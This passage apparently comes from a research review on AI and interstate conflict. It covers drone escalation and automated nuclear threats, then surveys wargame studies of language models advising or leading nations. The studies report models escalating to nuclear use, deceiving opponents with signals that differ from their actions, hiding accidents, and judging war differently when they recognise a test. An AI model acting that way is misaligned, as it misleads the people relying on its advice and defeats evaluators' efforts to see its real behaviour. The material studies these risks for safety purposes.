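| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 20 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.58 to 0.70 | 12 percentage points |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.58 to 0.62 | 4 percentage points |

If only one state has cheap machines, it can demand more without fighting. If both have them, a small misjudgement is enough to start a war, although the war may do less damage. Fearon's model treats each state as a single player, so it leaves out leaders who gain from a war while others suffer the harm. Machines may make this problem worse, since voters have less reason to oppose a war in which none of their soldiers die.

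Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest the opposite, since teams retaliated for the loss of a crewed aircraft but not for the loss of a drone. Real events in 2019 fit this pattern. In June, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump approved strikes in response but then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and US aircraft bombed the militia that Washington blamed. Tensions had risen in the meantime, so the death alone may not explain the difference.

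Milder reactions do not necessarily make war less likely overall, because officers are also more willing to shoot down drones than crewed aircraft. If they shot drones down five times as often, as Lin-Greenberg's survey suggests, each shootdown would have to be less than a fifth as likely to lead to a wider war for the total risk to fall. The wargames suggest a reduction that large, but they covered only the loss of an aircraft. A drone strike that killed the other side's soldiers could provoke as much anger as any other attack.

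Kenneth Payne, who ran the prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Alloui-Cros, has argued that human strategy grew out of an evolved psychology that machines don't share. Human commanders usually fear death, and that fear can restrain them. A machine feels no fear, so an enemy can't deter it by threatening to destroy it.

Fear can also cause wars. Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta partly on Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power. A frightened soldier may shoot at a harmless car, while a machine without fear could wait longer before firing, especially if its owner is willing to lose it. The people who order a war would still fear for themselves and their country, so a machine's lack of fear matters most if those people let machines decide when to escalate.

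### Speed

Machines can detect an attack and respond to it faster than people can discuss what is happening. Goldstein worries that this speed will force people to decide quickly too, and hurried decisions produce more mistakes. In a RAND Corporation wargame from 2020, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues found that the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The wargame illustrates how this might happen, but one game is not enough to estimate how often it would.

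Machines already react to one another in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour, while trading programs sold rapidly to each other. A five-second pause in one futures market helped stop the fall.

Rival armies could also build pauses into their systems, which would make both sides safer. But if striking first brings a large advantage, each has a reason to remove its pause, and neither can easily inspect the other's software. A government whose missiles can survive a surprise attack is in less danger, because it has time to check whether a warning is false.

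### Automated threats

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be disastrous for the side that made it. Suppose an opponent would lose 10 points by giving way and 100 in a nuclear strike. It will give way only if it thinks the strike is more than 10% likely. It won't believe that of a leader who would probably back down, but it might believe it of a machine that launches automatically.

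Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea in 2025 in survey experiments that presented British members of parliament and members of the public with a crisis over a Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that automated nuclear threats can be more credible than threats that leave the decision to people, and can make respondents more willing to back down. They consider this dangerous because it gives governments a reason to hand launch decisions to machines. Leaders in a real crisis may act differently from survey respondents, and might try to disable the system or attack it first.

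Automation could in principle prevent some wars. In Fearon's example of growing strength, B would have no reason to attack early if automation let it commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. But if both sides automate their threats, neither can back down when they misjudge each other. False alarms also become more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. A machine programmed to retaliate on warning would have launched. If such a machine had a 1% chance of firing by mistake each year, it would have about a 40% chance of doing so within 50 years.

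Automated threats come from governments rather than machines, so governments can agree not to make them. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country has to trust the other on this, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether a person or a program will give the order to fire.

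## How language models behave in simulated crises

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control any nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Language models may still shape the analysis and options those people receive. Researchers have therefore tested models in wargames, where players act as leaders or commanders in a simulated conflict. The models have often escalated, sometimes as far as nuclear strikes. It is less clear whether people would have done the same under the same rules.

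Before language models existed, the US military tried replacing human wargame players with computer models. In the first attempts, play became more "rational" but nuclear use became more common, as Lamparth, Corso and colleagues note in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), citing a historical study by J. R. Emery. Emery suspected that the computers left out the harms of war that can't be measured in money or equipment.

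### Eight countries run by one model

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had AI agents govern eight fictional countries for 14 turns, each representing one day. In each game, the same model ran all eight countries. Each turn, an agent could take up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and could also message the other agents. A separate model then described the consequences. Some games began quietly, some after an invasion and some after a cyberattack.

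The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 or a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began quietly. The simulated countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out.

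The game gave the models some reasons for conflict. Each country had a history and goals loosely based on those of a real one, and some aimed to change the world order. Because one model ran all eight countries, a slight tendency towards suspicion would appear in all of them and could lead to an arms race. Rivera and colleagues warn that their prompts probably influenced the results. No people played, so the study can't show whether human leaders would have been calmer.

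### A crisis near Taiwan

Lamparth and colleagues did include human players, recruiting 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president in a fictional 2026 crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first decided when American forces could fire and whether to use a new AI weapon. The president then used the weapon regardless of their advice, it misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams chose a response. The game offered 21 actions in total, none of them nuclear. In the main comparison, the researchers ran the same game 80 times with each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

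Later papers sometimes overstate the result. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues wrote only that the models "can be more aggressive". Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. A model chose more aggressive actions when it first wrote out a discussion among the team's members than when it only named the team's choices. With the discussion, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the experts' level, and only GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

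All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon help with targeting. The models and experts differed more clearly after the misfire, among teams that had begun with restraint.

| Players | Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move |
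|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The experts' 65% could be off by about 15 percentage points either way, so GPT-4 may not really differ from them. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gave up restraint more readily than the experts once people had died, and that difference is probably real.

Even this doesn't directly measure the models' own inclinations, because Lamparth and colleagues told each model to imitate a team of people. The models did this poorly. Their imaginary players rarely disagreed, and describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath didn't significantly change the choices. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the top priority, protecting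 American lives.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, who also ran the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, tested newer models in longer games that included nuclear weapons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. In each game, the players led two rival powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, one with more nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army.

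On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The signal said what the model intended to do, but the action could be different. Both sides moved at once. The models chose from written descriptions of 30 actions, and Payne gave each action a number that they could not see:

| Level | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
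| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces with nuclear weapons |
| 450 | Fire a tactical nuclear weapon at a military target |
| 850 | Threaten major cities with nuclear weapons |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

The side that chose the higher level gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the list. Only the side that had the accident knew the move was accidental.

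Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The models chose none of them in about 650 decisions, even when they were losing badly. They sometimes reduced the violence, but the mildest action they took was to return their forces to their original positions, which they chose 45 times.

Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an action at any nuclear level. After actions at level 450 or above, they de-escalated 18% of the time according to Payne's main results and 14% according to an appendix.

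The models also misled each other. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. When the stakes were low, 84% of Claude's actions matched its signals, but at levels between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts suggested that a model consider telling its opponent about an accident, but none did.

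The most surprising change came with deadlines. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, but all except one ended in an outright win by then. The table excludes wins by models playing against themselves, but the average levels include those games.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average level of action without a deadline | Average level of action with a deadline |
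|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 let its opponents take territory and reached level 450 only 17% of the time, but it reached that level in every game with a deadline. On the last turn of one game, it reasoned that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought the model very restrained.

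The deadline may not explain the whole change, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, both leaders were told that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean the execution or imprisonment of the country's leaders. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

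The models mostly stopped short of destroying cities, and full strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the game about an imminent strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Claude repeatedly threatened cities but never attacked them.

### What the 95% figure counts

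Reports about the study give 95% both as the share of games with nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, and as the share with tactical nuclear use. Payne's paper reports that at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in every game and both sides did in 95% of games. It also reports that at least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95% of games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives the correct figure for tactical use, but gives 95% instead of 100% for signalling by at least one side. Payne's blog post about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), says that tactical nuclear weapons were used in almost all games.

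That description is a little too strong, because Payne's category of tactical use covers every action at level 450 or above, including threats against cities that involve no launch. The category also appears to include accidents, since the same table counts the two strategic wars that GPT-5.2 did not choose. An accident could turn a nuclear threat at level 350 into a strike at level 450. The share of games in which a model deliberately fired a nuclear weapon may therefore be somewhat below 95%.

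Counting by game also makes nuclear use sound more frequent than it was, because one such action by either side is enough for a game to count. Payne's appendix lists 28 choices at level 450 or above that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, adding 42, they would be only about 11% of all choices. A player picking actions at random would have reached that level 20% of the time, because six of the 30 actions are at 450 or above.

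The result is still not reassuring, because a government that used nuclear weapons in one decision out of ten would be more dangerous than any in history. But most of the models' decisions stayed well below the level of nuclear use.

### Players that found ways out

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar escalation when they ran their own wargame, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026). AI players led two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. The players set their own aims and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They staged some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

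League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which shifted the balance in its favour. The players again defused the crisis, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game ended in nuclear strikes.

They suspect that escalation depends more on a game's objectives than on the models. Their evidence is thin because they ran three versions of one game only a few times each. And if Red kept its new weapons in the last version, the order might have been harmless without them. But the first two versions show that AI players don't use nuclear weapons in every crisis where they have them.

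### Training texts, objectives and menus

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, think models should be expected to escalate because of the texts they learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are mostly about threats and resolve. Strategists have written far less about how to stop a nuclear war after the first strike or how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because a threat deters only those who believe it. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, which models cannot learn from.

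Some evidence suggests that models repeat what is in their training text. In Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models the same nine rounds of a worsening crisis and had them choose what to do in the tenth, changing only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The reason may be that Japanese texts express more horror at nuclear weapons, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

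But training texts can't explain why a model behaves differently from one game to the next. GPT-5.2 had been trained on the same texts in the games with a deadline as in those without one. A model may learn arguments for both escalation and restraint from its training texts, with the situation affecting which ones it uses.

Payne suspects that later training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He can't confirm this without access to OpenAI's training methods. In GPT-5.2's case, he mainly credits the training with restraint, although Panda and Reddie say he blames it for escalation. Payne also suggests that models' lack of fear may play a part.

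The game's objective is a simpler explanation for part of Payne's result. Territory was the only measure of success, and a player gained it by choosing a higher level than its opponent. Payne also told the models in their prompts that backing down would lose allies or invite further challenges. Conceding brought no reward, so a human player who wanted to win would also have had little reason to concede, and the models' refusal to do so reflects the scoring as much as the models themselves.

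Still, models with the same objective behaved differently. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models without escalating much, while Claude won all six of its games by threatening more. Red was ordered to resolve the dispute on its own terms, which also allowed bargaining, sanctions or a conventional attack, and the order did not mention nuclear weapons. As with an instruction to win at any cost, more of the aggressiveness came from the model if a milder option would have worked.

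Instructions can also reduce escalation, as the prompt to reflect on de-escalation did in the 2025 wargame study of off-the-shelf models. A commander worried about a model's aggressiveness can therefore use instructions to reduce it, if the person writing them is also concerned about it.

The list of actions may itself encourage escalation. A menu with ten nuclear options out of 30 presents them to a player who might never have thought of them. It also leaves out compromises, such as withdrawing on condition that the other side does too. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) discusses the alternative, open-ended wargames in which players invent their own moves. But if League and Dawson's players still wrote their own moves in the version that ended in strikes, a menu isn't necessary for nuclear escalation.

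### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues gave models far fewer options and far more questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. In those 76, a model advises a real country and chooses among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

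The models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of responses for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Choosing at random among the five options would have produced a nuclear threat or nuclear use 40% of the time.

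These results are milder than Payne's, partly because a single question gives a model only one chance to escalate. Payne's games involved an average of 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of involving nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as an opponent that fights back, rules that reward the higher move, and Payne's broader definition of nuclear use.

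The models often contradicted themselves. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, 78% of the nuclear answers came from questions to which it also gave non-nuclear ones. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) had examined the same problem in free-form answers, and Jensen and colleagues summarise it as finding that rewording a prompt or just running it again could change the decision. An inconsistent model poses a different danger from one that consistently favours escalation, because an officer who asks once can't tell whether the answer is typical.

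A model can also be consistent without being restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the escalation questions and chose no escalation more often than any other model, 58% of the time. But it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses. Testers could therefore rank it as the least or the most aggressive of the eight models, depending on whether they care more about its usual advice or its most extreme advice.

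How often models chose a nuclear option depended heavily on which country they advised, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The models may have been following countries' real policies, as some did when they cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not significantly change the rate for the other five models.

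Jensen and colleagues also checked whether their menu of answers had pushed models towards force. They repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, and models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all the nuclear-policy topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives of their own, only one of which had a nuclear element. In 28 cases, at least one of the two reviewers thought the alternative resembled the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. A fixed menu therefore seems to hide some peaceful compromises, but removing it would probably not change most answers.

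### What a fair test against people would need

None of these studies had people and current models play the same nuclear crisis under the same orders. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, but they recommend that future researchers do. Lamparth and colleagues came closest, but the models they tested are now several generations old. They also asked the models to imitate people, whereas a fair test would have the models make their own decisions.

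League and Dawson propose an experiment that would use one version of one model in one scenario and vary two things: whether players choose their own aims or receive an objective, and whether they write their moves or pick from a list. If human teams played under the same four conditions, researchers could see whether people also turn to nuclear weapons when told to settle a dispute on their own terms. If people do so as often as the model, the objective explains the escalation. If the model escalates more in all four conditions, the difference lies in the model.

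Running the games with people would be expensive. Suppose that people used nuclear weapons in 20% of games and a model did in 40%. Researchers would need about 80 games from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. League and Dawson's four versions would then take 320 games with the model, which a computer could finish in hours, and 320 with people. The human games would require more than 1,400 experts if the teams were as large as those that Lamparth and colleagues used. A cheaper test could compare people and models in only two versions, with and without the objective.

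Running one model more times would not make its results representative of AI in general. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Researchers would need to test several models and repeat the test as developers release new ones. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) also recommends shuffling the order of the options and changing which country the model advises.

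The scoring should reward peace. In Payne's game, a losing player could not end the danger by making a small concession. Researchers could offer a settlement that lets a player keep part of the disputed territory, and raise the share until each player accepts. This would apply the earlier idea of a gradually improving peaceful option to a wargame. Researchers should also record what players chose before any accident changed it.

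Making the players take the game seriously is harder. League and Dawson note that wargames encourage people to act more than they would in reality, and Panda and Reddie suspect that people in wargames are too willing to use nuclear weapons. There has never been a nuclear war between states to check this against. Models may also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, and *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports such a difference in their judgements about war. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that their actions would have real consequences, but researchers can hardly convince human experts of the same. The fairest solution is probably to tell both people and models that they are playing a game, and to treat the results as evidence of how they behave in games.

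A third group, human teams advised by a model, would be closest to how armed forces are likely to use AI. People might ignore reckless advice, or trust it because it arrives quickly and sounds confident. If the advised teams escalated more often than teams working alone, the model would have made war more likely even though people made every decision.
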